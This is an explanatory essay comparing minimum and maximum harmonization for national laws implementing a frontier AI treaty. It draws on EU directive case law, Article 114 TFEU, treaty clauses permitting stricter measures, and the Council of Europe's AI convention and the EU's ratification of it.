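# Minimum versus maximum harmonization for national laws under an AI treaty

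## What minimum and maximum harmonization mean

Harmonization means bringing several states' laws on a subject into line with a common rule. Under minimum harmonization, the rule is a floor that every national law must meet but may exceed. Under maximum harmonization, also called full or complete harmonization, the rule is also a ceiling, so national laws must meet it but may not exceed it on the matters it covers. The distinction comes mainly from European Union law, where governments and companies have disputed it in fields as different as landfill and magazine vouchers. The drafters of a treaty on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models, which laws often define by the computation used to train them) would face the same choice.

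Treaties bind states, and mostly do not bind companies. If governments agree in a treaty that AI developers must report serious accidents, developers do not owe any reports on the day it enters into force. Each party (a state bound by the treaty) first has to pass an implementing law, which is a national statute that tells firms what to report and by when, names the authority that receives the reports, and sets the fine for failing to report. Some constitutions make ratified treaties part of domestic law automatically, but even there, a clause beginning "each party shall require" gives a judge no penalty to impose. Companies would therefore have to follow separate national statutes, and the treaty's drafters have to decide how far those statutes may differ.

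EU directives work in much the same way, so the case law on them is useful here. EUR-Lex's *European Union directives*, an official summary, explains that a directive binds member states to a result but leaves them the form and methods. States must "transpose" it (write it into national law), generally within two years. Until they do, a person can sometimes rely on its clear terms against the state, but never against another private party. (An EU regulation, such as the EU AI Act, needs no transposition and binds firms directly.) One large difference is enforcement, since few treaties have anything comparable to the EU's system. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can take a state that transposes badly to the European Court of Justice, and the state may end up paying a fine.

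### One deadline under each model

Suppose an AI treaty requires every party to make developers report serious AI incidents within 72 hours of discovering them. One party thinks that is too long and wants a 24-hour limit.

| Deadline in the national law | 72 hours as a floor | 72 hours as a ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | Allowed | Breach of the treaty |
| 72 hours | Allowed | Allowed |
| 96 hours | Breach of the treaty | Breach of the treaty |

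As the bottom row shows, maximum harmonization doesn't let states adopt weaker rules, because the treaty standard is also a minimum. The two models differ only for a state that wants stricter rules. Suppose the treaty sets a 72-hour reporting deadline and a developer reports at hour 40. Under maximum harmonization, the developer has complied in every party. Under minimum harmonization, the same report is on time in most parties but sixteen hours late in one that has set a 24-hour deadline.

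Gold-plating means adding national requirements beyond what the common rule demands when putting it into national law. The 24-hour deadline is an example, and a demand for a notarized translation of each report would be another. The term is usually critical, and business groups use it to object to the cost, but the practice is lawful under a floor. Pre-emption means that a higher level's law displaces a lower level's law on the same matter. If courts enforce a ceiling, a developer fined for reporting at hour 40 could ask the judge to disregard the 24-hour rule, and the judge would have to agree. If the treaty has no such courts, the strict state is still in breach of the ceiling, but the developer may have to pay the fine while governments argue.

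*Stricter Standards*, Krämer and Onida's paper on EU environmental law, defines a stricter measure as one that goes further in the same direction as the common measure. A national rule that goes in a different direction is "other" law, and permission to be stricter does not cover it. The paper also distinguishes stricter rules from rules on matters the common act does not cover. For example, an EU directive required states to assess the environmental impact of power lines at least 15 kilometres long. A national law that requires assessments for power lines from 5 kilometres is stricter, but one that requires them for golf courses is neither stricter nor laxer, because the directive did not deal with golf courses.

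If the treaty requires incident reports within 72 hours, a national 24-hour deadline is stricter, and a duty to report less serious incidents probably is too. A duty to report the theft of computer chips falls outside the subject, so a state could impose it even under maximum harmonization. A state that replaced the 72-hour report with a much fuller one after ten days would be taking a different approach, and it would violate the treaty under both models, however good the ten-day reports were.

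### How EU law tells a floor from a ceiling

Krämer and Onida point out that academics invented the phrases "minimum harmonisation" and "maximum harmonisation", and that the EU treaties refer only to "more stringent" national measures. Legislators have since adopted the terms. Article 5 of the NIS2 Directive, the EU's cybersecurity law of 2022, is headed "Minimum harmonisation". Its text, reproduced in RGPD's *Minimum harmonisation*, lets states adopt or keep provisions that ensure a higher level of cybersecurity, provided these are consistent with their other duties under EU law. Like the hypothetical treaty, NIS2 sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. It requires an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. A state that wanted the early warning sooner would rely on Article 5.

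The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which replaced an earlier one, sets an equally explicit ceiling. Article 3, in the text on EUR-Lex, bars states from keeping or introducing provisions that diverge from the directive, "including more stringent or less stringent provisions", unless the directive itself allows them. The recital behind that article, in a document of the Council of the European Union, cites as reasons a genuine internal market with a high and uniform level of protection and the existing case law of the Court. States have until 9 December 2026 to write the new directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024).

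Clauses like these settle most cases. Where an act has no such clause, lawyers look at its legal basis. The EU may legislate only where its treaties give it power, and every act names the treaty article it rests on. An environmental act normally rests on Article 192 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU). Article 193 then lets any member state keep or introduce more stringent protective measures if they are compatible with the treaties and the state notifies the Commission. Because the Treaty already grants this permission, the directive need not repeat it. Article 153(4) plays the same role for social policy. Krämer and Onida report that states notify the Commission under Article 193 only in exceptional circumstances and that the Commission does not check.

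Article 114, the basis for acts that build the EU's internal market, contains no general permission of this kind. Such acts are meant to hold goods and services to one set of rules everywhere, and a stricter national rule works against that. The legislature can still choose to set only a minimum standard. Krämer and Onida cite the directives on package holidays (1990) and unfair contract terms (1993) as internal-market acts with an express minimum clause. The legal basis therefore creates a presumption, which the text of the act may overturn.

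The presumption can fail in the environmental field as well. An EU regulation on waste shipments lists the grounds on which a state may object to a transfer of waste. In Krämer and Onida's reading of the case law, a state that adds a ground overrides the list rather than adopting a "more stringent" measure. Smaller details of wording also matter. The phrase "at least" suggests minimum harmonization, and a closed list of permitted departures suggests maximum harmonization.

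*Models of Harmonisation* (2018) is critical of these tests, describing the Treaty as evasive on the question and the Court's rulings as scattered and seemingly irreconcilable. That criticism seems right for acts without an express clause on whether they set a floor or a ceiling, but too harsh for acts that have one. The first Product Liability Directive, which the Council adopted in 1985, had no such clause, and nobody knew for certain which it set until the Court decided in 2002.

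### Ceilings in court

In *Commission of the European Communities v French Republic*, an advisory opinion to the Court that covered two cases, Advocate General Geelhoed (2001) describes one of the cases that settled it. María Victoria González Sánchez contracted hepatitis C from a blood transfusion at a hospital in Asturias and sued the company that owned the hospital. Under a Spanish consumer law of 1984, she had to prove only her injury and its cause. The hospital could then avoid liability only by showing that she alone was at fault, or that the cause was chance or force majeure. But in 1994 Spain had transposed the Product Liability Directive, and under the new statute the older provisions no longer applied to defective products. The new statute also required the victim to prove that the product was defective. González Sánchez relied on the older, more generous law.

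The Court ruled against her in *González Sánchez* (C-183/00). It held that where national law gives victims rights under a general liability system with the same basis as the directive's, transposition may limit or restrict those rights. Mondaq's *Liability of Manufacturers* quotes the ruling. The common rule therefore took away protection that Spanish patients already had.

The reasons appear at more length in a companion judgment of the same day, in which the European Court of Justice in *Commission of the European Communities v French Republic* (2002) ruled against France. France had made shops and other suppliers liable on the same terms as manufacturers, had allowed claims for property damage below the directive's threshold of 500 euros, and had withheld two defences from manufacturers who took no steps to avert the harm. Its government argued that the directive left room for more protection.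 The judges disagreed on four grounds:

- The treaty article on which the directive rested gave states no possibility of departing from it.
- The directive's purpose was undistorted competition, free movement of goods and the avoidance of differences in consumer protection, and a stricter national law creates exactly such differences.
- The directive had no minimum clause, although the EU had put one in other consumer directives, such as the one on unfair terms.
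- The departures it did allow were few, narrow and exhaustively specified.

In *Directive 85/374/EEC concerning liability for defective products*, White (2017) calls the result maximum harmonisation by default. The third ground is the most relevant to treaty drafters, because the judges inferred an upper limit on national law from the directive's silence.

The other leading case, *VTB-VAB* (C-261/07), concerned sales promotions. Belgian law prohibited nearly all "combined offers", in which a customer who buys one thing gets another free or at a discount. Total Belgium gave holders of its loyalty card three weeks of free breakdown assistance with every 25 litres of petrol. VTB, which sells breakdown assistance, sued to stop the offer. In a joined case, a lingerie shop called Galatea sued the publisher of the weekly magazine *Flair* over a voucher for 15% to 25% off at other lingerie shops.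 In both disputes, a business that stood to lose customers to the offer invoked the stricter consumer law.

In *VTB-VAB v Total Belgium and Galatea v Sanoma* (2009), the European Court of Justice held that Belgium's ban on combined offers could not stand. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 lists 31 practices that are unfair in all circumstances, and combined offers are not among them. For any unlisted practice, a court must assess whether the particular offer is misleading, aggressive or otherwise unfair, and a blanket ban omits that assessment. France, which intervened in support of Belgium's position, had argued that a duty to prohibit unfair practices does not stop a state from prohibiting others to protect consumers better. That argument treats the directive as minimum harmonization. The Court answered that the directive harmonized the field fully, and that states may not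 adopt stricter rules "even in order to achieve a higher level of consumer protection".

The ceiling also constrained national courts before December 2007, the deadline for states to apply the directive. Both disputes arose before then, and the judges held that, until the deadline, national courts must avoid, as far as possible, interpreting domestic law in a way that would seriously compromise the directive's aim.

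The state's 24-hour deadline would breach a ceiling like this one even if the state could show that faster reports save lives.

### Floors in court

The landfill case, *Deponiezweckverband Eiterköpfe* (C-6/03), shows how much freedom minimum harmonization can leave states. An association of German districts that ran a landfill near Koblenz wanted a permit to keep filling two cells after 31 May 2005 with waste that had been treated only mechanically. The regional government refused because German regulations did not allow it. Those regulations transposed an EU directive that told states to cut the biodegradable waste going to landfill by certain percentages before certain dates, and Germany had chosen higher percentages and earlier dates. The association argued that the German rules were stricter than EU law allowed.

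Jans describes the Court's answer in *Minimum Harmonisation and the Role of the Principle of Proportionality*. The directive's wording and broad logic showed that its targets were minimum reductions, and the Treaty article that is now Article 193 allowed Germany to exceed them. The national court had also asked whether the stricter rules had to satisfy the EU principle of proportionality, under which a measure must be suitable for its aim and no more restrictive than necessary. The Court said that the principle applies to the part of a national law that enforces the minimum but, so long as no other Treaty provision is involved, not to the part that goes further, because member states are entitled to decide the extent of protection.

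Jans finds the second half of this remarkable and rejects the reason for it, because a court can ask whether a measure works, and whether a less restrictive one would work equally well, without changing the level of protection the state has chosen. The objection is sound. If a state required incident reports by fax within 24 hours, for example, a judge could strike out the fax requirement and keep the deadline. Under current law, the main check comes from the rest of the Treaty, above all the rules on free movement of goods and services. A state has to justify a strict rule that obstructs trade between states, as product rules often do and landfill rules seldom do.

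In *TSN* (C-609/17) the Court went further and held that the extra national protection fell outside EU law altogether. *Minimum Harmonisation and Fundamental Rights* (Tecqmenne, 2020) describes the facts. An EU directive guarantees workers at least four weeks of paid annual leave. Marika Luoma, a laboratory assistant in Finland, had seven weeks under her collective agreement. She was on long sick leave and asked to carry her remaining annual leave over to a later date. Her employer allowed this only for the four weeks that EU law guarantees. In a joined case, Tapio Keränen, who had five weeks, got the same answer. Both relied on the right to paid annual leave in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights.

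The Court held that the Charter did not apply to leave beyond the four weeks the directive requires. The Charter binds states only when they are implementing EU law, and a state that grants extra leave is using its own power rather than implementing the directive. The minimum clause recognizes that power but did not create it. Finland could therefore attach conditions to the extra leave that it could not attach to the first four weeks.

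Advocate General Bot had advised the opposite. In his view, the option to be more generous comes from the directive, so a state that uses it acts under EU law and must respect the Charter. An earlier judgment, *Alemo-Herron*, supports his view. In it, the Court refused to let the United Kingdom use a minimum clause to bind the buyer of a business to collective agreements that others negotiated after the sale, because this would harm the very essence of the buyer's freedom to conduct a business. Tecqmenne treats *TSN* as the Grand Chamber's choice between the two approaches, and thinks it depended heavily on the limited role the Treaty gives the EU in social policy. So it may not apply in the same way to other fields.

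The treaty might also oblige parties to keep incident reports confidential. Under the reasoning in *TSN*, that duty might not cover a report that a firm must file at hour 24 only because the incident-reporting state's national law demands it, unless the drafters extend the duty to such reports.

### The exits from a ceiling

A ceiling raises an obvious worry about the state that discovers a danger the common rule missed. For internal-market acts, Article 114 TFEU answers it with a procedure in paragraphs 4 to 10. (The first Product Liability Directive rested on an older article with no such procedure, which is one reason France had no way out.)

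Paragraph 4 covers a state that already has a stricter law when the EU acts. The state may ask to keep that law on grounds of "major needs", which include public security and human health, or to protect the environment or the working environment. Paragraph 5 covers a state that wants to introduce a stricter law afterwards, and is much more restrictive. The state must both produce new scientific evidence relating to the environment or the working environment and have a problem specific to it that arose after the EU measure.

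In both situations the state notifies the Commission and explains its grounds. Under paragraph 6, the Commission then has six months to approve or reject the national law. It checks whether the law discriminates arbitrarily, disguises a restriction on trade or obstructs the internal market. If the Commission does not decide in time, the law counts as approved, but it may extend the period by up to six months if the matter is complex and human health is not in danger. When the Commission approves a law, paragraph 7 requires it to examine immediately whether the common rule should change for all member states.

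Under paragraph 8, a state that meets a specific public health problem in a harmonized field can bring it to the Commission, which must immediately consider whether to propose new measures. If a state misuses its powers under the article, paragraph 9 lets the Commission or another state go to the Court without the usual preliminary steps. Under paragraph 10, the EU measure may, in appropriate cases, include a safeguard clause that lets states take provisional action for non-economic reasons, under EU supervision.

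In March 2003 Austria invoked paragraph 5 when it notified the Commission of a draft law of the province of Upper Austria, which would ban genetically modified seed and transgenic animals there. A 2001 EU directive had already harmonized the rules for releasing such organisms, requiring a case-by-case risk assessment before each approval. Austria cited a study of GMO-free farming as its evidence. It argued that the province had a specific problem because its many small and organic farms would find it hard to keep modified crops out of their fields.

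The Commission consulted the European Food Safety Authority, which found nothing new in the study that would justify a ban, and rejected the law in September 2003. The Commission added that small farms exist in every member state, so the problem was not specific to one. Austria and the province sued, lost in 2005, and lost their appeal in 2007. The judges saw no convincing evidence that Upper Austria had unusual ecosystems that required a separate risk assessment. Because the conditions are cumulative, failing one was enough. A change in the common rule finally helped Austria in 2015, when the EU amended the directive so that states could restrict the cultivation of these crops on their own territory.

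The 24-hour deadline would be no safer if an AI treaty copied these paragraphs word for word. A state that had the deadline before the treaty could plead public security under paragraph 4, but a state that wanted it afterwards would fail the first condition of paragraph 5, since most AI incidents have nothing to do with the environment or the workplace. The design favours states that legislate early and leaves little room for those that learn something later. This seems the wrong way round for a technology that changes every few months, and drafters who want a usable exception would have to widen the grounds.

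They might also consider who decides such requests. Krämer and Onida criticize the Commission's handling of them as biased towards the internal market, incoherent and largely out of public view. They find it unacceptable that the Commission rejected states' health grounds for restricting dangerous substances. They also note that it tolerated some GMO-free zones and national asbestos bans that were hard to reconcile with EU law.

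### Acts that mix the two

Describing a directive as either a floor or a ceiling is a simplification. A ceiling applies only to the subject matter of the act, and legislators often fix some points within an act while leaving others open. White reports that the Commission prefers to call this "targeted" maximum harmonisation, and that some scholars call it half-harmonisation.

The first Product Liability Directive set a ceiling, as the González Sánchez case confirmed, but it left states some choices. Each state could decide whether a manufacturer can escape liability by showing that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. Luxembourg and Finland were the first to abolish that defence. States could also cap a manufacturer's total liability at no less than 70 million euros, and Germany, Spain and Portugal did so.

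The directive also had a savings clause, a provision that expressly keeps certain national laws in force. Victims retained their rights under contract law, the general law of liability, and special schemes that already existed when the EU notified the directive to the states. In the judgment against France, the European Court of Justice read this clause narrowly. A state may keep a claim that rests on a different ground, such as the manufacturer's fault or a warranty against hidden defects, but not a general system that competes with the directive's own.

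White discusses several later cases that drew the line between permitted and forbidden national rules in places a layperson might not guess. Denmark could hold suppliers liable for a manufacturer's fault, but could not extend the manufacturer's no-fault liability to them beyond the cases the directive lists. France could apply strict liability to damage to professional equipment, because the directive covers only damage to property for private use. Germany could give patients a right to demand information about a medicine's side effects, because the directive does not regulate information.

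Forty years after the directive, lawyers were still arguing over which national claims it ruled out. In *LF v Sanofi Pasteur*, a French woman who had become ill after a vaccination was too late to sue under the directive, so she tried to sue the manufacturer for its fault in failing to monitor the product and warn of its risks. Tulibacka (2025), in *European Union Product Liability Law and its (Uncertain) Future*, argued that this should fail because a court cannot find a lack of vigilance without first finding the product unsafe, and an unsafe product is a defective one, which the directive already covers. The Court nevertheless allowed such claims if the wrongdoing goes beyond the existence of a defect, for example where a manufacturer knowingly leaves a defective product on the market, according to Mondaq's *Sanofi Pasteur SA an important ECJ ruling on defective products*.

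Sometimes the mixture of minimum and maximum harmonization results from a political retreat. The Commission proposed the Consumer Rights Directive as a single maximum-harmonization law to replace four older directives. Several governments feared for their own consumer laws, and by the time the directive passed in 2011, most of the material on unfair terms and consumer sales had been removed.

An AI treaty could mix the models in the same way. It might fix the 72-hour deadline and the reporting form, so that one report serves everywhere. It could also set a minimum list of incidents that trigger a report, which parties may extend, and leave fines to each party. The strict state could not impose its 24-hour deadline, but it could make developers report kinds of incident that other parties ignore.

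### The default in international law

Unlike an EU directive, an AI treaty would fall under general international law, which starts from the principle that states are free to act unless a rule prohibits it. The Permanent Court of International Justice held in the *Lotus* case of 1927 that restrictions on the independence of states cannot be presumed. If a treaty obliges its parties to require reports within 72 hours, a party that requires them within 24 hours therefore meets that obligation and goes beyond it.

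Many treaties explicitly confirm that parties may adopt stricter rules than the treaty requires. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances allows more stringent measures, the 1961 convention on narcotic drugs allows stricter controls, and the Council of Europe's convention on AI allows wider protection. Strictly speaking, these clauses are unnecessary, but they are useful because a government that dislikes a neighbour's strict law could otherwise argue from the treaty's purpose that the parties wanted uniformity, as the European Court of Justice did in 2002.

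Other treaties can limit a state's freedom to adopt stricter rules than the AI treaty requires. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety measures, a state that wants more protection than international standards provide must have a scientific justification. In 1998, the European Community lost a dispute under this rule over its ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. A strict national AI law could likewise comply with the AI treaty but violate a trade agreement.

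International law can set ceilings, but governments have to agree on them expressly. The Montreal Convention of 1999 sets out when airlines must compensate passengers on international flights, and says that people can claim damages for matters it covers only under its conditions and within its limits. In *Stott v Thomas Cook* (2014) the UK Supreme Court applied that rule to a wheelchair user whom an airline had treated badly on a flight home from Greece. The airline had broken disability rules that would otherwise have entitled him to damages for injury to his feelings, but he received none because the convention does not provide for them.

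Silence on whether states may adopt stricter rules therefore has opposite effects in EU law and in an ordinary treaty. In the Product Liability Directive it produced a ceiling, because the directive was meant to build a common market and a court could enforce that purpose. In an ordinary treaty it leaves every party free to set a 24-hour deadline, and drafters must write an explicit limit into the text if they want to prevent parties from demanding anything stricter than 72 hours.

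## The case for letting states go further than the treaty

A floor is the default in international law, and its supporters give four reasons to keep it in an AI treaty: governments agree more easily when none has to weaken its law, stricter states can correct a weak text, comparing different national rules shows which safeguards work, and a national parliament can respond to a new danger before a treaty conference does. Most of the direct evidence comes from the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, the first binding international treaty on the subject, which opened for signature in September 2024. The Council of Europe is a human rights organization of 46 states, separate from the EU.

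### No state has to weaken its law

Some governments will enter the negotiations with strict AI laws already in force. If the treaty set a ceiling below that level, those governments would have to repeal parts of their laws and justify the weaker safety rules to their parliaments. If it set a floor instead, only states below it would have to change their laws. This argument assumes that strict states would rather stay out than give up their laws, and that the treaty would be worth much less without them. Both assumptions are plausible for the EU, which has a comprehensive AI law and a market that few developers want to lose.

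The EU's behavior also fits the argument. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) reconstructs the Council of Europe negotiations from interviews. In 2022 the European Commission deliberately slowed the talks until it had a mandate from the member states, because the EU was still writing its AI Act and wanted no conflict between the two. Once the talks began in earnest, European negotiators accepted a looser text in exchange for a more global treaty. They could do so because the convention would not weaken the AI Act. Germany, France and Spain were among the states that put wide participation ahead of an ambitious text.

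The best objection comes from the same episode. A strict state that loses nothing under a weak treaty has little reason to push for a strong one. The AI Act already protected people in the EU, so the concessions reduced protection for people elsewhere. Under a ceiling, the EU would have had to bargain over every clause, because the treaty's level of protection would have become its own. A floor may therefore make agreement easier partly by lowering the standard that states agree on.

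Supporters can reply that the realistic alternative was a treaty without the United States. According to Hoxtell, American officials made clear from the start that they could accept binding rules for public authorities and companies working on their behalf, but not for the rest of the private sector. That reply seems right about this negotiation, but it doesn't show that a floor always has such small drawbacks.

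### Stricter states can correct a weak text

When negotiators decide by consensus, the least willing government can block anything it dislikes, so the treaty ends up close to what that government will accept. If the treaty also sets a maximum, no other state can go further. If it sets only a minimum, a government that failed to get a stricter rule into the treaty can still pass it as national law.

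The Council of Europe talks support the premise. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, examined the published drafts and concluded that the negotiators had lowered the level of protection, notably by deciding to regulate private companies only indirectly. Civil society groups had pressed for explicit bans on unacceptable uses and for obligations that covered early research, but governments broadly resisted prescriptive rules on research. Meta, Microsoft and IBM were among the companies that took part in plenary sessions, but Hoxtell notes that private-sector attendance fell considerably after the working draft of July 2023. The companies had realized early that the treaty would contain little for them to oppose.

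The ozone treaty shows how one state can adopt a stricter law before the common rule is tightened. In 1990 the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main ozone-depleting chemicals, by 2000. Germany decided in 1991 to phase them out by 1995. In 1992 the parties moved the deadline for industrialized countries forward to 1996. New measurements of ozone loss and the arrival of substitutes were major reasons for the change, so Germany's example was at most one of the causes. But if the treaty had barred stricter national laws, the German law would have breached it.

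A stricter national law can make up for a weak treaty only where that law applies. Germany's stricter landfill targets protect German groundwater, but a stricter German rule on training frontier models protects Germans only if the dangerous model comes from a German developer or one that wants German customers. An accident in which a model escapes its developer's control could begin in whichever party to the treaty has the weakest law and spread from there. For that kind of risk, the strictness of the treaty's minimum standard matters far more than permission to exceed it. The case for letting states go further is stronger for harms that happen where people use a system, such as discrimination by hiring software, because each state can regulate its own employers.

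### Differing rules show what works

Nobody yet knows which safeguards for frontier AI are worth requiring. A rule that developers report accidents within 24 hours might let a regulator stop one from spreading, or it might only produce hasty reports that developers have to correct later. Nobody will find out if every state must use the same deadline. Letting some states try a shorter one would allow the others to see whether it works before copying it.

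The Council of Europe relied on a version of this argument in its own preparatory work. According to Stoyanova, its 2020 feasibility study gave three advantages of a framework treaty, which lays down broad principles and leaves the details to states. Such a treaty would avoid detailed legal obligations that might be premature, make states more willing to join, and avoid rigid rules that might obstruct innovation. Justice Louis Brandeis expressed the underlying idea in 1932, when he wrote that a single American state may "serve as a laboratory" and try experiments without risk to the rest of the country.

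Other governments have to see the results, and the convention provides some channels for this. Each party must report on its measures within two years of joining and periodically after that. The parties can also exchange information on legal and technological developments through the Conference of the Parties, where all of them are represented.

Frontier AI is poorly suited to such experiments, though. A small number of firms offer much the same models in many countries. If a firm follows the strictest rule everywhere for simplicity, no group under a laxer rule is left for comparison. The worst accidents are also rare, so even after ten years without one, it would be hard to tell which law had prevented them. Brandeis's condition fails as well, because a failed experiment with a frontier model may well harm people outside the state that tried it.

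These difficulties are greatest for rules meant to prevent disasters, and much smaller for procedures that generate data every month. If one party required incident reports within 24 hours and another within 72, then within a year or two officials could compare how many reports arrived, how many needed correction, and how often an early warning let anyone act.

### Treaties change slowly

Under Article 28 of the convention (Council of Europe, 2024), an amendment takes effect thirty days after all parties have accepted it, so one parliament that never votes on it can hold up everyone else. The explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) describes this procedure as meant mainly for fairly minor procedural and technical changes. The drafters expected bigger changes to be made through separate protocols.

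It took five years to get from the Council of Europe's first committee on the subject, set up in September 2019, to a signed convention. The committee that negotiated the text held its first plenary in April 2022, seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. If a treaty with this amendment rule set a ceiling, a government that discovered a new danger would have to persuade every other party before going beyond the agreed rule, whereas under a floor it would have to persuade only its own legislature.

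An opponent can answer that a treaty can be designed for faster amendment. If the parties to the Montreal Protocol cannot reach consensus, they can tighten controls on chemicals it already lists by a two-thirds vote, provided the majority includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the developed countries voting. The decision binds every party, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the official notice. A ceiling that can be amended this way need not lag far behind the technology. National legislatures can be slow too. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024.

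A floor can also become outdated, and states acting alone can only make it stricter. Suppose a treaty covers models above a certain amount of training computation and requires a particular safety test for each. If better methods make smaller models dangerous, any party can lower the threshold in its own law. If the test turns out to be useless, no party can drop it until the treaty changes. A floor therefore needs a quick amendment procedure too, but less urgently than a ceiling does, because wasting money on a useless test is less serious than the harm an outdated ceiling can do by prohibiting a necessary precaution.

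Governments seem unlikely to give a two-thirds majority that sort of power over AI. They did so for a list of industrial chemicals with known substitutes, but in the Council of Europe they insisted on unanimity even for technical changes. As long as AI treaties require unanimity for such changes, this argument is probably the strongest of the four.

### How treaties write the permission

The clauses that allow stricter national measures differ in how one tells that a law goes further.

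| Clause | What it leaves open to states | What counts as going further |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, Article 2(11) | "More stringent measures" than the controls on ozone-depleting chemicals | Larger cuts or earlier dates |
| Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, Article 39 | Controls "more strict or severe" than the convention's | Tighter control of a drug |
| ILO Constitution, Article 19(8) | Any law, award, custom or agreement with "more favourable conditions" | A better position for workers |
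| Council of Europe AI convention, Article 22 | A "wider measure of protection" | Broader protection, for example a better position for a person |

The ozone clause is the easiest to apply because the obligations are mostly percentages and dates, and a 1995 deadline is clearly stricter than a 2000 deadline.

Article 39 of the drugs convention, for example, lets a state apply the controls for more strictly scheduled drugs to those on a lighter schedule, as far as it thinks necessary or desirable for public health or welfare. Because the state makes that judgment itself, other parties have little to contest. The article permits only stricter control, so Uruguay and Canada could not rely on it when they legalized cannabis, even though they did so partly because they thought a regulated market would protect health better than prohibition.

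The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour standards, put its clause protecting stronger national rules in its constitution, so the clause applies to every convention and recommendation the organization adopts. It covers customs and collective agreements as well as statutes. It also prevents a government from citing a new ILO convention as the legal reason for weakening better protections. A government may still weaken them for other reasons, as long as it does not go below the minimum.

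A treaty on frontier AI would do better to copy the ozone wording, which allows "more stringent" measures, than the labour wording. A 24-hour reporting deadline is plainly more stringent than a 72-hour one. Whether it gives anyone "wider protection" is more debatable, because the report goes to a regulator and no particular person is better off when it arrives. The Council of Europe's explanatory report illustrates "wider protection" with a person who ends up in a more favourable position. That fits a convention about individual rights, but frontier safety rules mostly create duties towards authorities.

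### The Council of Europe's AI convention

Article 22 rules out any reading of the convention that would limit a party's ability to grant wider protection. According to the explanatory report, which does not claim to be an authoritative interpretation, the article safeguards domestic law and binding international instruments, both existing and future. The first draft, from June 2022, already had an article headed "Wider protection" (Council of Europe, 2022).

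In practice, the treaty sets few specific requirements for a state to exceed. Article 8, for example, obliges parties to have "adequate" transparency and oversight requirements suited to the context and the risks. A state that makes developers label every synthetic image can meet this obligation, but a state that asks much less quite possibly can too. According to the explanatory report, parties may rely on existing laws and may use legally non-binding measures such as guidance. Stoyanova argues that this abstraction doesn't necessarily make the obligations less robust, since parties have to interpret them consistently with human rights law. That may hold when a court is deciding whether a welfare algorithm discriminated against someone, but it doesn't give frontier developers specific deadlines to meet or tests to run.

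The convention also leaves out much of what a frontier treaty would regulate. It excludes national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It does not cover research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A party may regulate the training of unreleased models as strictly as it likes, but the convention sets hardly any minimum standard for it.

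One of the hardest fights was over whether to cover private companies. The EU wanted the obligations to apply to them by default, with states able to opt out. The United States, backed by Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, wanted companies excluded unless a state opted in. Hoxtell concludes that the opt-in side won, but Article 3 still obliges every party to address the risks from private actors. Each party declares whether it will do this by applying the convention's principles and obligations to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures", and it can change its declaration at any time. According to the explanatory report, those measures may be administrative or even voluntary.

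The convention therefore has two floors for companies, and each party picks one. Norway declared that it will apply the full set of obligations, while Ukraine chose other appropriate measures. Most signatories have not yet made a declaration and can wait until they ratify. AlgorithmWatch and other civil society groups warned that leaving companies out would "send a dangerous signal". Their concern is reasonable if the goal is uniform protection, since a company in a state that chooses voluntary measures may notice no change.

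By October 2026 the convention was still not in force. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada, but only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts only towards the total of five. The convention takes effect at least three months after the fifth ratification, so even if four states ratified in December 2026, it could not bind anyone before April 2027.

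This record weakens the claim that a floor makes agreement easy. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian news article whose title means roughly "easy to sign, harder to keep", reports the analysis of the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law". It has the form of binding law, but so far it works mainly as a signal. A government gains some credit by signing and doesn't yet have to change much at home, though it must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. Ratification may need a parliamentary vote, a legal review and perhaps new legislation. Once the convention is in force, the Conference of the Parties would also begin to interpret it and follow how states carry it out. None of these obstacles comes from letting states be stricter, and a ceiling would probably have added another. Still,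 21 signatures are weak evidence that states have agreed to do anything.

### The EU meets the floor with a ceiling

The European Parliament consented to ratification in March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Parliament, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). National ministers approved it in April. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) provides that the EU will implement the convention "exclusively" through the AI Act and other relevant EU law, and describes the Act's rules as "generally based on full harmonisation". The EU also declared that it will apply the convention's obligations to private companies through the AI Act.

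Only the EU becomes a party. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) explains that the EU alone has the power to conclude a treaty that could affect common EU rules, and that this convention could do so because it overlaps heavily with the AI Act.

If Denmark wanted to demand more transparency from AI providers than the AI Act does, Article 22 of the convention would not help, because it preserves the freedom of "a Party" and Denmark is not one. Even if Denmark were a party, Article 22 only stops the convention from blocking stricter national rules, and the obstacle here is EU law. The drafters foresaw this in Article 27, which has parties that are EU members apply EU rules in their relations with one another, and does the same for other parties bound by those rules. According to the explanatory report, that covers states that take part in the EU's internal market,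 which could include Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein.

The convention's floor is legally compatible with the AI Act's ceiling, which has exceptions. A floor permits a party to go further without obliging it to let its own regions or member states do so. The ceiling is an internal EU matter, much as bills in the US Congress to override state AI laws are an internal American one. The EU as a whole can exceed the convention and in many respects already does. But the EU then holds the freedom that supporters of a floor want for individual states. This weakens the argument from experiments most, because 27 of the Council of Europe's 46 members will largely share one set of rules and can't learn much from each other about alternatives.

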